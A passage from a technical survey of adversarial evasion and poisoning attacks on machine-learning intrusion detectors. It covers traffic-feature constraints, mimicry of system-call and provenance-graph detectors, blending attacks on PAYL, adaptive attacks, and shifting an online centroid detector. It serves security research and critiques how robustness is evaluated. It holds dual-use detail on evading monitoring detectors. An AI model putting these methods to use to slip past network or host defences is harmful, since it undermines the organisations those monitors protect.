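For example, an infected computer and a server might exchange 11 packets in one flow. The computer sends six requests of 250 bytes each. The server answers the first five with 800 bytes each, and the sixth, which ends the conversation, gets no answer. The flow therefore contains 5,500 bytes. Each reply takes the server 0.1 seconds, and the computer waits 0.3 seconds after each reply before sending again, so the flow lasts 2.0 seconds.

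With $n$ packets, $B$ bytes and duration $D$, the mean gap between packets $g$ and the byte rate $r$ are

$$g = \frac{D}{n-1}, \qquad r = \frac{B}{D}$$

which gives a mean gap of 0.20 seconds and a byte rate of 2,750 bytes per second.

Now suppose the attacker makes the computer wait 0.7 seconds instead of 0.3. This one change raises the duration to 4.0 seconds and the mean gap to 0.40 seconds, and lowers the byte rate to 1,375 bytes per second. Delay changes neither the packet count nor the byte count, so the product $g \times r$ stays at $B/(n-1)$, or 550 bytes, however long the computer waits. If the three features are the axes of a graph, delays can reach only points along one curve. An attack that edits each feature independently searches a box around the original point, and almost all of that box lies off the curve.

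The table shows what some of these edits would require.

| Edit | Duration (s) | Mean gap (s) | Byte rate (bytes/s) | Traffic that would produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2,750 | The original 11 packets |
| Delay the requests | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1,375 | The same packets, sent later |
| Change only the duration | 4.0 | 0.20 | 2,750 | 21 packets and 11,000 bytes |
| Change only the mean gap | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2,750 | None: the flow would have 6.67 gaps |
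| Raise only the byte rate | 2.0 | 0.20 | 10,000 | None under the usual limit of 1,500 bytes per packet: 11 packets would average 1,818 |
| Lower only the byte rate | 2.0 | 0.20 | 1,375 | 11 packets and 2,750 bytes |

No ordinary traffic could produce the edit to the mean gap or the increase in the byte rate. The attacker can make the edit to the duration only by adding ten packets and 5,500 bytes. If the detector also uses the packet count and the edit leaves that count at 11, no traffic can match the edited values.

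The lower byte rate is different because this attack cannot reach those values, although many harmless flows may have them. The server's replies alone contain 4,000 bytes. Replies determine the number and size of the packets received and contribute to every total that combines both directions. They also limit timing, since the smallest gap in this flow is the server's 0.1 seconds. If the computer needs each answer before sending the next request, the flow must last at least 0.5 seconds.

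An attacker who controls both the infected computer and the server it contacts can change the requests and the replies, but one who scans another organisation's server can influence the replies only through the requests. Two attackers with the same software and the same knowledge of the detector may therefore be able to make different changes to the traffic.

### Why features do not convert back into packets

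An attacker might first find feature values that evade the detector and then build packets to match. Pierazzi and colleagues call the second step the inverse feature-mapping problem. It generally has no direct solution, because many packet sequences give the same features and some feature values correspond to no packets. The attacker also cannot follow gradients back to the packets, because feature extraction involves steps such as counting and sorting that do not respond smoothly to small changes.

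The attacker has to modify the traffic, recompute the features and check how they changed. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to do this search. One starts with random changes and learns from the results which kinds help. The other computes the gradient in feature space and looks for changes to the traffic that move the features in roughly that direction.

Either way, the altered object usually differs from the target in features the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$:

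$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta$$

Here $\delta^{*}$ is the change the attacker wanted. Suppose the attacker in the example wants the flow to last 4.0 seconds without lowering the byte rate. The flow then needs 5,500 more bytes, which the attacker can add by padding each of the six requests from 250 to about 1,167 bytes. This achieves the intended duration and byte rate, but it also doubles the mean gap and the average packet size, which rises from 500 to 1,000 bytes. The server may also respond differently to longer requests.

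Side effects of turning a feature-space attack into real traffic can help or hurt the attacker. If the feature-space attack has already lowered the detector's score as far as the attack's rules allow, the real version can do no better. If the feature-space attack stops just past the decision boundary, side effects may push the sample deeper into the normal region or back across the boundary.

Attacks on host detectors can also change features that the attacker did not intend to change. Pierazzi and colleagues took working code from harmless Android apps and inserted it into malicious ones, choosing pieces with features that a detector associates with harmless apps. Each piece needed other code to run, which added further features. The attack still evaded DREBIN, a malware detector that examines an app without running it, and a hardened version of DREBIN. The attacker had full knowledge of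 both detectors, and producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

### What three kinds of constraint allowed

Feature-space rules can come from data or from knowledge of the domain. In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020) inferred them from two public datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Their rules for NSL-KDD allow a feature to accompany a protocol only if at least one training record contains both, which leaves 112 features for TCP but only 27 for UDP. When an edit breaks a rule, their algorithm repairs the rest of the record. For example, if the attack changes the service of a UDP flow to FTP, which uses TCP, the algorithm switches the protocol to TCP and sets to zero any feature that TCP flows do not have.

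Sheatsley and colleagues found that more than 95% of attempted evasions succeeded under these rules, about the same as on two image datasets without such rules. In one run on NSL-KDD, the attack changed only about four features per record. When the attacker could control just five features chosen at random, about 50% of attempts still succeeded. They conclude that constraints do not make a domain robust.

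That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because the rules record which values occurred together, not whether the attack would still work. A UDP attack relabelled as an FTP session is different traffic and may no longer work as an attack. Sheatsley and colleagues say that an attacker who must also preserve the attack's behaviour still has considerable latitude, but the success rates above 95% come from the looser rules. The rules also restrict each feature separately once the protocol is fixed, so they cannot express a relation such as byte rate equals bytes divided by duration. The detector was also weak before any records were altered. In the NSL-KDD run, it classified 2,532 of 6,416 unaltered attack records as normal, and the adversarial attack targeted only the remaining 3,884.

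In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) wrote the rules by hand. They call a feature vector feasible if some raw data would produce it, and their formulas link features that must change together. One formula keeps an average between the minimum and the maximum, and another makes one feature equal to the ratio of two others, as is needed for the byte rate. At each step, the attack finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a linked family, the attack changes one representative feature and recalculates the others. If the result is too far from the original, the attack halves the change and tries again.

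The detector was a neural network that looked for infected machines in CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic from a Czech university. Its input was one-minute summaries of each machine's connections on 17 ports, and the attacker could alter 432 of the 756 features. The detector caught 397 of 407 malicious samples before the attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the neural network succeeded 99% of the time at a straight-line distance of 16 between the original and altered feature vectors.

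A distance of 16 is hard to translate into actual traffic, but Chernikova and Oprea give an example at a distance of 14. The infected machine opens 12 extra connections and sends 87 packets of 1,292 bytes on each, about 1.3 megabytes in total. The original malicious traffic is unchanged, which is a good reason to think the attack would still work.

The log entries for the added connections show no packets coming back from the server, which is the weak point of this example. The connections use TCP, in which the server normally has to answer before any data flows. Chernikova and Oprea assume that the attacker controls this outside server and keeps it from replying. The dataset contains a similar record, with 110 packets sent and none received, so such entries can appear in a log. But an ordinary connection would generate replies, and these would alter features that the attack leaves unchanged.

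Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, altered packets. Their attacker knows nothing about the detector's model and never sees its output. The attacker may change the timing of the malicious packets and insert extra ones, but may not delete or reorder the originals. In the main experiments, the attacker could add at most half as many packets as there were originally, and the altered attack could take at most five times as long as the original.

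The attack has two stages. First, a neural network trained on the attacker's own traffic samples proposes a feature vector $f^{*}$ that looks normal and lies close to the malicious one. No real traffic need have exactly these features. Second, a search tries many altered versions $\hat{t}$ of the original traffic $t$ and keeps the one whose features come closest:

$$\min_{\hat{t} \in \mathcal{M}_s(t)} \; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{E}'(\hat{t}), f^{*}\big)$$

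The set $\mathcal{M}_s(t)$ contains the alterations that keep the attack working, $\mathcal{E}'$ is the attacker's copy of the feature extractor, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a distance. Han and colleagues tested this on two kinds of attack traffic, six models and two sets of features. The evasion rate ranged from 17.71%, for an isolation forest tested on a flood of traffic from many machines, to 99.42%, for the Kitsune detector's neural networks tested on traffic from the Mirai botnet.

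These rates count individual packets or flows that the detector originally caught, not whole attacks. The Mirai test contained 8,079 malicious packets, and Kitsune originally caught about 92% of them. At an evasion rate of 99.42%, roughly 40 packets still trigger alerts, and one alert may be enough for an analyst to find the infected machine.

Han and colleagues also replayed the altered traffic on test networks to see whether the attacks still worked. The Mirai scan found the same eight devices but took 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8. A port scan found the same three open ports but took about four times as long. The changes weakened the flooding attacks more. One lost 36% of its bandwidth and another lost 39%, and the researchers could not measure the effect on the target. They describe the function of all six attacks as preserved, although a flooding attack depends heavily on bandwidth.

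| | Sheatsley and colleagues | Chernikova and Oprea | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Attacker's knowledge of the model | Full | Full | None |
| Source of the limits | Values that occur together in the data | Formulas linking the features | Operations on packets |
| Reason to expect a working attack | Each record fits its protocol | The attack only adds traffic | Replay on a test network |
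| Success rate | Over 95% | 99% at distance 16 | 17.71% to 99.42% |

The studies also differ in their detectors, data and what the attacker knows, so the lower rates in the last column do not measure the effect of moving from features to packets. Knowledge of the features mattered in Han and colleagues' tests. Against Kitsune, the evasion rate for a port scan fell from 97.66% when the attacker knew every feature to 35.56% when the attacker knew none. For Mirai it fell only to 83.46%.

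The evasion rate also depended on how the attack searched for changes to make. Han and colleagues compared their method with an earlier traffic-level attack that used similar operations and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Despite this advantage, the earlier attack did worse in every comparison. On Mirai traffic, with an isolation forest as the detector, it evaded detection 0.52% of the time, while the new method reached 33.63%. More knowledge cannot put an attacker at a disadvantage if the permitted changes are the same, so the earlier search probably missed many evasions that existed.

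Later results do not show that attacks on real traffic are generally weaker. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) reviews several of these attacks. A 2022 method by Tan and colleagues, which alters packets as the attacker sends them, evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. TANTRA, also from 2022, changes only the delays between packets and evaded detection 99.99% of the time on average over eight attacks. Its attacker has a smaller feasible set than the one Han and colleagues assume, but needs more knowledge, in the form of a recording of normal traffic from the target network.

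### Whether testing features also tests traffic

Feature-space tests are much easier to run than traffic-level ones, and some researchers argue that they are enough. In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (draft, October 2025), elShehaby and Matrawy reason that every change to traffic eventually becomes a change to features, so testing neural networks in feature space "inherently evaluates their robustness against problem-space attacks".

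The premise is true, since a detector that reads only features can react to traffic only through them. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which feature vectors the test covers and how well it searches them. For each attack, let $P$ be the set of feature vectors that the attacker's real traffic can produce, and let $S$ be the set that the feature-space test permits. Write $R_P$ and $R_S$ for the detector's worst-case robustness over each, and $M$ for the score that the test measures. If $S$ contains all of $P$, then

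$$R_S \le R_P \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_S \le M$$

The first inequality supports elShehaby and Matrawy. If a complete search of $S$ finds no evasion for an attack, then none exists in real traffic either. Pierazzi and colleagues prove this as a theorem, which states that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding rules.

But this argument holds only for a complete search, not for a sample of attacks, because the two inequalities don't determine whether $M$ is larger or smaller than $R_P$. Suppose that 40 of 100 attacks have an evasion somewhere in $S$, and that packets can produce an evasion for only 10 of those 40. The detector's true robustness to real traffic is then 90%. An attack that finds evasions for only 5 of the 40 gives a score of 95%, which is too high, while a better attack that finds 30 gives 70%, which is too low.

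elShehaby and Matrawy used FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient and moves every feature by the same amount $\varepsilon$. They trained five networks with one to five hidden layers on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Without an attack, all five detected at least 99.9% of malicious flows. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the detection rate was 70% with one hidden layer, 53% with two, 29% with three, 33% with four and zero with five. On images of handwritten digits, the deeper networks did no worse than the shallowest.

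These results suggest that deeper detectors are easier to evade with FGSM, although some of the deeper networks also had much wider layers, which may have contributed. The results don't establish that the shallow networks are robust, because an attack with more steps might find evasions that FGSM missed, and the 70% detection rate could then drop sharply. The deepest network's detection rate is already zero, so a stronger attack could not lower it. But that rate was measured on edited feature vectors, and the experiment does not show that any packets would produce them.

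Even a complete search within these limits could miss changes that an attacker can make, because $S$ does not contain all of $P$. The features are measured in standard deviations, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows each to change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If flow durations had a standard deviation of ten seconds, the test would permit changes of up to one second. The attacker in the worked example added two seconds just by waiting, and could have waited longer. A small box around the original features thus includes impossible traffic and leaves out easy changes. Rules learned from a dataset may likewise permit a combination of features that breaks the attack and forbid a valid one that is missing from the dataset.

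A feature-space attack may find an evasion that the attacker cannot produce in real traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues give a sufficient condition for being able to produce it, which is that for every feature change the rules allow, some valid transformation makes exactly that change. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately. The flow of 11 packets shows why it fails for traffic.

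Unconstrained edits to traffic features can produce values that contradict one another. In a 2026 study, Ennaji and colleagues directly altered five features of industrial network traffic, including packet count, duration and mean gap, once with random noise and once with a search that queried the detector. Roughly 44% to 67% of the altered samples failed a check of whether their values still agreed with one another.

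The true share of impossible samples may be lower than the share that failed the check. In the same study, the researchers changed only the timing of real packets and recomputed the features, and up to 47.7% of the samples from one class of attack still failed. Packets with those timings would produce exactly those values, so the check must reject some possible samples. Ennaji and colleagues attribute these failures to odd results in samples with few packets.

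Distance in feature space could still serve as a rough measure of the attacker's effort for targets that the attacker can approach. On Mirai traffic, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the distance to a target feature vector and the delay and extra packets needed to approach it, after discarding every target that the search had failed to approach. The correlation therefore cannot be used to distinguish reachable targets from unreachable ones, and a feature-space test does not settle that question either.

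### When the monitor and the target see different traffic

The feasible set described so far depends on the assumption that the detector and the target receive the same packets and interpret them in the same way. Ptacek and Newsham showed in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998) that this assumption can fail. A network monitor sits at a different point in the network from the target and runs different software, so it may accept a packet that the target ignores or miss one that the target accepts.

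Whether the attack works depends on what the target receives, but the features are computed from what the monitor receives. An attacker who can add packets that only the monitor counts can change the features without affecting the attack, and no longer has to balance the two. In the earlier table, doubling the duration without changing the mean gap or the byte rate required ten more packets and 5,500 more bytes. A server might respond to such packets or close the connection, but if it ignores them, this change becomes feasible.

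Ptacek and Newsham wrote about detectors that match signatures in packet content. Han and colleagues report that evasions from that line of work had almost no effect on the learned detectors they tested, because the older methods mainly manipulate content, which these detectors do not read. But the attack by Han and colleagues inserts some packets that the monitor includes in its statistics and the target disregards. This mismatch, which earlier evasions used to hide content from signature detectors, can also distort the averages and counts that a learned detector uses.

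Whether an attacker can make such a change depends on the network. A device that discards or repairs irregular packets before they reach the monitor could remove the difference, which is an example of Pierazzi and colleagues' preprocessing constraint. One operating system might also respond to packets that another ignores. In Han and colleagues' replay tests, the altered attacks worked on the test networks, but the same alterations could fail elsewhere.

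A mismatch between the detector and the target can also arise when both receive every packet. Many detectors compute features over separate time windows, while the target receives a continuous stream. Ennaji and colleagues studied an attacker on industrial networks who slightly changes the timing of packets, but not their contents or order, so that some fall into a neighbouring window. The attacker never queries the detector and needs no recording of normal traffic, only a rough idea of the window length.

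They tested three models on fourteen classes of attack from two datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense, with timing changes of up to one second. On ToN-IoT, the success rate was below 2% for five of the seven classes, including scanning and password guessing, but reached 41% for ransomware against a neural network. On DataSense, it reached 96% for a slow attack that ties up a server's connections. The method works only if a flow spans several windows and has packets near a boundary between them, and many attacks don't produce such flows.

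The highest figures probably overstate the evasion. A window that loses all its packets produces no record, and the main success rate includes it as an evasion. But the packets have only moved to the next window, where the detector may still catch them. Ennaji and colleagues define a second rate that excludes the emptied windows and so better measures how often the detector misclassified the traffic it received.

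Larger timing changes also made the attack easier to notice. On one class of ToN-IoT traffic, a monitor that compared packets with their expected timing missed 92% of the altered traffic when timing changes were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when the limit was one second. Another check, which measured how much the gaps between packets vary within each flow, missed over 90% at every limit. It failed largely because of the test's design, since the researchers had used almost the same measure to limit their timing changes.

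Feature-space rules rarely allow for either kind of mismatch. A rule that a flow's packet count must match the number of packets the target received would wrongly exclude Han and colleagues' inserted packets. A rule that limits how far each feature may move from its original value would exclude a window that lost half its packets because of a small delay. A researcher defining the feasible set for a particular network therefore has to know what the attacker can send, where the monitor sits, what equipment handles the packets before they reach it, and how it groups them.

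## Attackers who know which defence is in place

An adaptive attack is designed to beat the particular defence it faces. White-box access concerns only what the attacker knows, so a white-box attack is not necessarily adaptive. For example, a researcher can give the attacker every parameter of a detector and then run a standard method such as FGSM, which takes no account of how the defence works. An attacker who has never seen a parameter can still design an adaptive attack by knowing what kind of detector the target uses and exploiting what that kind fails to detect.

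Suppose a known evasion tool sends packets at even intervals, and a security team adds a check for even spacing. The check will catch an attacker who has the check's full code but runs the tool unchanged, but it may miss one who has only heard about the check and makes the intervals slightly irregular.

Researchers often test a new detector on attacks that predate it, so the attacks cannot have been designed to evade it. In intrusion detection, this has produced strong early results at least three times, and each time an adaptive attack overturned them.

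### Sequences of system calls

A program makes a system call when it asks the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. In the 1990s, Forrest and colleagues recorded the calls that programs make in normal use and stored every run of six consecutive calls in a database. A run of six missing from the database counts as a mismatch, and many mismatches suggest an attack. In the developers' experience, attacks often produced radically abnormal sequences, but those attackers had no reason to care about the order of their calls.

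Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave the attacker a reason. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can predict most of its database, since the same software behaves much the same on different machines. In a mimicry attack, the harmful calls are spread through a longer sequence that the detector accepts as normal. Let $A$ be the set of sequences that raise no alarm and $M$ the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's purpose. A mimicry attack exists if and only if the two sets overlap:

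$$A \cap M \neq \varnothing$$

Here $M$ serves as the feasible set. For this kind of detector, a program can search the overlap exhaustively in less than a second. If the search finds nothing, that proves no evasion exists within the chosen $M$. Such a proof is rarely possible with later detectors.

Wagner and Soto tested pH, a descendant of Forrest's system, with a published attack of 15 system calls on a file server. pH detected the original attack, and the first search for a mimicry version found none, because three of the calls could not occur without a mismatch. Wagner and Soto then gave the attacker a different goal that does similar harm and needs only eight calls. This time the search found a sequence of about 135 calls, eight of which carried out the attack, with no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have helped. The detector was robust as long as the set of attacks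 $M$ contained only versions of the original attack, but failed once $M$ included another way to do similar damage.

Wagner and Soto checked the sequence against the database but did not run it on a protected machine. They also tested only one attack, one server program and one detector. They considered this enough to show that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

Later detectors also recorded where in the program each system call came from, which made mimicry harder. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* (Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, 2005) presented a technique for evading these detectors too.

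### Byte frequencies in packets

Network detectors that read packet content had a similar history. Attackers had begun to use polymorphic attacks, in which each copy is encoded differently so that the copies share no signature. PAYL, a detector by Wang and Stolfo, seemed able to catch them. It learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length and flags packets whose frequencies differ. Web requests are mostly printable text and encoded attack code is not, so a polymorphic attack stands out however often its encoding changes.

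This reasoning assumes that the attacker tries to make each copy differ from the last but doesn't try to make it resemble normal traffic. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues objected in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) that PAYL's designers "do not consider an advanced attacker" who knows about the detector and tries to evade it.

They first confirmed the original claim by training PAYL on 14 days of web traffic and attacking it with CLET, a public tool that pads its polymorphic attacks to look somewhat more like normal traffic. PAYL caught every CLET attack at thresholds that flagged at most 1 in 10,000 normal packets.

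Fogla and colleagues then designed a blending attack, which encodes and pads its content so that its byte frequencies match those of normal traffic. Their attacker knows which detection method the target's network uses, but not the trained profile or the exact threshold, and controls a machine that already communicates with the target. The attacker could estimate the profile from 8 to 14 normal packets, or from 18 to 40 for a second version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

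The blending attack evaded both versions of PAYL at all three packet lengths tested. Lowering the threshold only forced the attacker to spread the attack over more packets. Even when PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets, more than any team could review, an attack of five 730-byte packets got through. Fogla and colleagues judged the version that counts byte pairs only marginally better than the simpler one.

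Fogla and colleagues suggest that PAYL could count pairs of bytes a certain distance apart and choose the distance at random during training. An attacker who knows the whole design would still have to guess the distance. This is more durable than keeping the design secret, because a defender who suspects a leak can retrain with a new distance. However, they had only preliminary results for the idea.

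### Graphs of a machine's history

More recent host detectors use a provenance graph, a record of how events on a machine led to one another. Its nodes are programs, files and network connections, and its links are events such as a program reading a file. If a browser writes a file that later runs and contacts an unknown server, the graph connects all three steps. Researchers expected this history to protect the detectors from the mimicry that had defeated earlier ones based on short call sequences.

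*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) examined five such detectors and found that they discard much of the history. A graph keeps growing, but a model's input must have a fixed size, so the detectors cut the graph into small pieces and summarise them. Unicorn, one of the five, looks at most three steps away from each node, so beyond that distance it cannot distinguish harmless activity that an intruder starts on purpose from the legitimate activity it copies. In detectors that summarise all the pieces together, adding enough of this harmless activity also dilutes the malicious part.

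Goyal and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the machine's logs and add activity to programs the attacker already controls, but must leave every step of the original attack in place. They do not assume that the attacker knows which detector is running. They tested more than 100 attack graphs, and every one evaded all five detectors. However, the graphs come from only two intrusions, and 100 of them record the same browser attack, so the result covers little variety in attacks.

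RL-S2V, a general method that learns by trial and error how to alter graphs, served as a comparison. In seven days, it produced no evasions of StreamSpot, a relatively simple detector that the mimicry attack always evaded.

### Old attacks on new detectors

Several newer designs respond to this result. *MirGuard* (2025) presents a detector built specifically to resist manipulation of the graph. Others report that they withstand existing mimicry attacks:

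- *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) tested CAPTAIN, which was unaffected. CAPTAIN detects attacks with cautious rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms, so added normal activity has much less influence on it.
- *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection after running the code that Goyal and colleagues released. The detector learns how each program normally behaves, and added activity that is out of character for a program makes it more suspicious.
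- *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) recreated the attack with 1,000 to 5,000 added links and found a modest drop in accuracy. Goyal and colleagues had tried up to about 100,000 against Unicorn.

There are plausible reasons why the 2023 attack should fail against these designs, but it was developed against older detectors. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent would try to add only activity that is typical of the program, which the released code was not written to do.

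In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban (2026) tested a similar idea on four detectors that judge each node separately. Their attack, Contorter, makes a malicious node resemble a harmless node of the same type. They also attacked one of the four detectors, Flash, with two versions of the older mimicry attack. The table shows Flash's average recall over eight datasets.

| Attack | Access to Flash | Designed for this kind of detector | Recall | Average number of links added |
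|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72 | 0 |
| Older mimicry, links only | White-box | No | 0.85 | 780,576 |
| Older mimicry, links and node descriptions | White-box | No | 0.43 | 3,409,971 |
| Contorter | Black-box | Yes | 0.33 | 86,430 |
| Contorter | White-box | Yes | 0.08 | 134,247 |

The first version of the older mimicry attack follows the robustness test that Flash's developers released, and it made Flash detect more attacks. Contorter did better than both older versions even without access to the detector, so on these data the design of the attack mattered more than white-box access.

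The advantage is uneven. On the three datasets from OpTC, a simulated company network, the second version of the older mimicry did about as well as white-box Contorter, although Flash already missed most attacks there. Across the four detectors and seven datasets, white-box Contorter lowered average recall from about 0.80 to 0.21, but on OpTC it had little effect on any detector except NodLink. Nasr and colleagues also built the comparison attacks themselves. They did not test CAPTAIN or ProvAgent, so it is still unknown how either would perform against an attack designed for it.

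All of these attacks leave accurate records in the logs. *SoK* (2026), a review of how host detectors reason about time, points out that an attacker could also delete or falsify records. Most detectors based on provenance graphs exclude this possibility from their attacker model.

### Why detectors of altered inputs are most exposed

Some defences leave the intrusion detector unchanged and add a second model that looks for signs of deliberate alteration. Let $s(x)$ be the intrusion detector's score, with an alert at $t$ or above, and $c(x)$ the second model's score, with an alert at $\tau$ or above. To evade both, the attacker needs an altered attack $x'$ in the feasible set such that

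$$s(x') < t \qquad \text{and} \qquad c(x') < \tau$$

A standard attack tries only to lower $s$. It may leave obvious marks in the process, because nothing in its objective discourages them, and the second model learns to recognise those marks. A high detection rate then shows that this attack method leaves marks, but not that every evasion must. An adaptive attack takes both conditions into account, for example by minimising

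$$\max\{\, s(x') - t,\; c(x') - \tau \,\}$$

and succeeds if the result is below zero.

An ordinary intrusion detector can rely partly on behaviour that an attack needs in order to work, such as contacting ports in a port scan. Detectors of altered inputs rely on traces of particular evasion methods, which the intrusion itself usually does not need. An attacker who knows about such a detector can therefore switch to another evasion method, if one exists, without weakening the intrusion. This makes tests against an unaware attacker especially misleading for these detectors.

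In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a study from image research, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen published defences, several of which were designed to detect altered inputs. The designers had already attempted adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defences with attacks better suited to each one. Even an adaptive test can therefore miss attacks that work.

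The image results do not prove that similar defences fail on network traffic. A network attacker can make fewer changes, so there might be no feasible version of the traffic that evades both detectors. Checking whether one exists requires a search that takes both detectors into account.

### Detecting altered packet timing

Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) proposed two models of this kind in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The NIDS these models protect is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal traffic. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic less accurately, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack.

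The evasions come from PANDA, a 2024 method by Swain and colleagues. PANDA turns 235 packets into a greyscale image in which each row encodes one packet's addresses, ports, length and time since the previous packet. It then applies one FGSM step to the 32 columns that encode the time. The attacker knows the model's type and features and prepares the evasion on a surrogate.

Both new models concentrate on timing because that is what PANDA alters. The Residual Localisation Detector measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error $E$ falls in the timing columns:

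$$S = \frac{E_{\text{timing}}}{E_{\text{total}}}$$

It flags an image when $S$ is at least 0.16. For traffic from internet-connected cameras, $S$ averaged about 0.04 before the alteration and 0.32 after. The other model, the Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency Detector, is a small autoencoder trained only on the timing values. It flags traffic whose timing values it reconstructs poorly.

| | Residual Localisation | Perturbation Consistency |
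|---|---|---|
| Form of the altered traffic | Values in memory | Packet files, saved and read back |
| Altered samples caught | 38,947 of 39,058 (99.7%) | 1,323 of 1,342 (98.6%) |
| Clean samples flagged | 2 of 39,058 | 1 of 1,342 |

On traffic from one smart light bulb, the first model caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service-detection attacks. It missed only 111 samples overall, so these two cases can account for at most about 150 of the 39,058 samples, too few to affect the average much.

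The difference in the form of the traffic matters more. Packet files store times in whole microseconds, and each timestamp must be later than the one before. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic and read it back, these limits undid much of the change, and the NIDS gave it nearly the same score as the original attack. They tested the first model on values that the saved packets did not reproduce, and the second on traffic that the NIDS would probably have detected by itself. Neither test used traffic shown to evade the NIDS after being saved as packets.

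Bunzel and Siwakoti also do not report how often the altered traffic evaded the NIDS. As printed, their formula for the FGSM step increases the reconstruction error, and they chose the step size at which this error was highest. A larger error should make the NIDS more likely to flag the traffic, so the description may contain a mistake. If it does not, the first model was tested on alterations that enlarge the timing error, whereas a successful evasion would have to keep the total error small.

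Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker is unaware of both models, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work. In their test, the defender knows which part of the traffic the attacker changes, while the attacker does not know that anyone is checking it. They acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields and kept the timing close to normal might evade both models.

### When an unaware attacker is a fair assumption

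Many attacks are not aimed at a particular organisation. Someone who sends the same attack to a million addresses does not know which detector each network uses and gains little by tailoring the attack to any one detector. For judging a defence against this attacker, PAYL's perfect result with CLET matters much more than the blending attack. Requiring every defence to withstand an adaptive attacker could lead researchers to reject a detector that uses few resources and would stop most of the attacks a network receives.

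Wagner and Soto argue that this assumption may not last, because many attacks come from automated scripts. If a detector becomes popular, the people who write the scripts have a reason to build in a way around it. The attack they studied already included code that automatically tried to escape a common restriction on which files a program can reach, and the same code appeared in scripts for attacking unrelated programs. An attacker who runs such a script benefits from this code without understanding it or knowing which defences the target uses. The assumption is therefore safer for a rare defence than for a widely used one.

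The assumption that attackers do not know which defence is in place also fits some defences better than others. PANDA's attacker collects normal traffic, trains a surrogate model and calculates changes to packet timing in order to evade a particular kind of detector. That attacker might not know about a second model, especially if it is new or the organisation keeps it secret. The assumption is reasonable for mass attacks because those attackers do not care which defences a target has, but that reason does not apply here. It would become more plausible if someone packaged PANDA as a tool that others ran unchanged.

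An evaluation that assumes an unaware attacker can show that a detector catches attacks made by a named method, with stated settings and at a stated false-positive rate, as long as the attacker does not respond to the detector. This does not establish general robustness to evasion. The ProvAgent paper reports "strong robustness", but its evidence supports only the narrower claim that the mimicry code released in 2023 does not defeat ProvAgent on the dataset tested.

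## Attackers who influence the training data

An attacker who can influence the training data may be able to change the detector and then carry out the original attack unaltered. How much the attacker can achieve depends on the kind of access they have.

### Reading the data, writing to it and sending traffic

An attacker with read access can copy the training data and train a surrogate that closely matches the detector. This helps with evasion but does not change the detector. An attacker with direct write access can alter the stored dataset by adding records or changing features or labels.

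An attacker with indirect access can influence the training data without breaking into the machine that holds it. If an organisation retrains its detector on recent traffic, anyone who sends traffic into the network may contribute to the next training set. This attacker can add records but cannot edit or delete existing ones, and does not choose the labels. Not choosing the labels may not matter much, because any of the attacker's traffic that nobody notices is likely to be labelled as normal in the training set.

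Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this attacker as able to add training data but not change existing data. They calculate how far such an attacker can shift one simple anomaly detector.

### Moving the centre of normal activity

The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point $x$ whose coordinates are its features. It keeps the mean $c$ of $n$ training points and raises an alert when a new point lies more than a radius $r$ from $c$. Because normal activity changes over time, the detector also learns from the points it accepts:

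$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

Each new point has a weight of $1/n$, and older points gradually lose influence.

Suppose the attacker wants to send an attack $A$ that lies outside the radius. The attacker first sends harmless points just inside the radius, on the side nearest $A$. Each time the detector accepts one, its centre moves slightly towards $A$. The accepted region moves with it, so the next point can lie a little further out. Eventually the region includes $A$, and the attack raises no alert.

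Let the displacement $D$ be the distance that the centre has moved towards $A$, measured in radii. The attacker's best choice is a point exactly on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of $A$. That point lies a distance $r$ from the centre, so it increases $D$ by $1/n$. If the attacker supplies every point, the displacement after $i$ points is

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

This has no upper limit. The attacker can move the centre any distance, with an effort proportional to that distance.

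Now suppose that the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the points. Kloft and Laskov assume that the normal points average out at the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by $D/n$ on average. The expected change with each new point is

$$E(D_{i+1}) - E(D_i) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\nu - (1-\nu)\,E(D_i)\Big)$$

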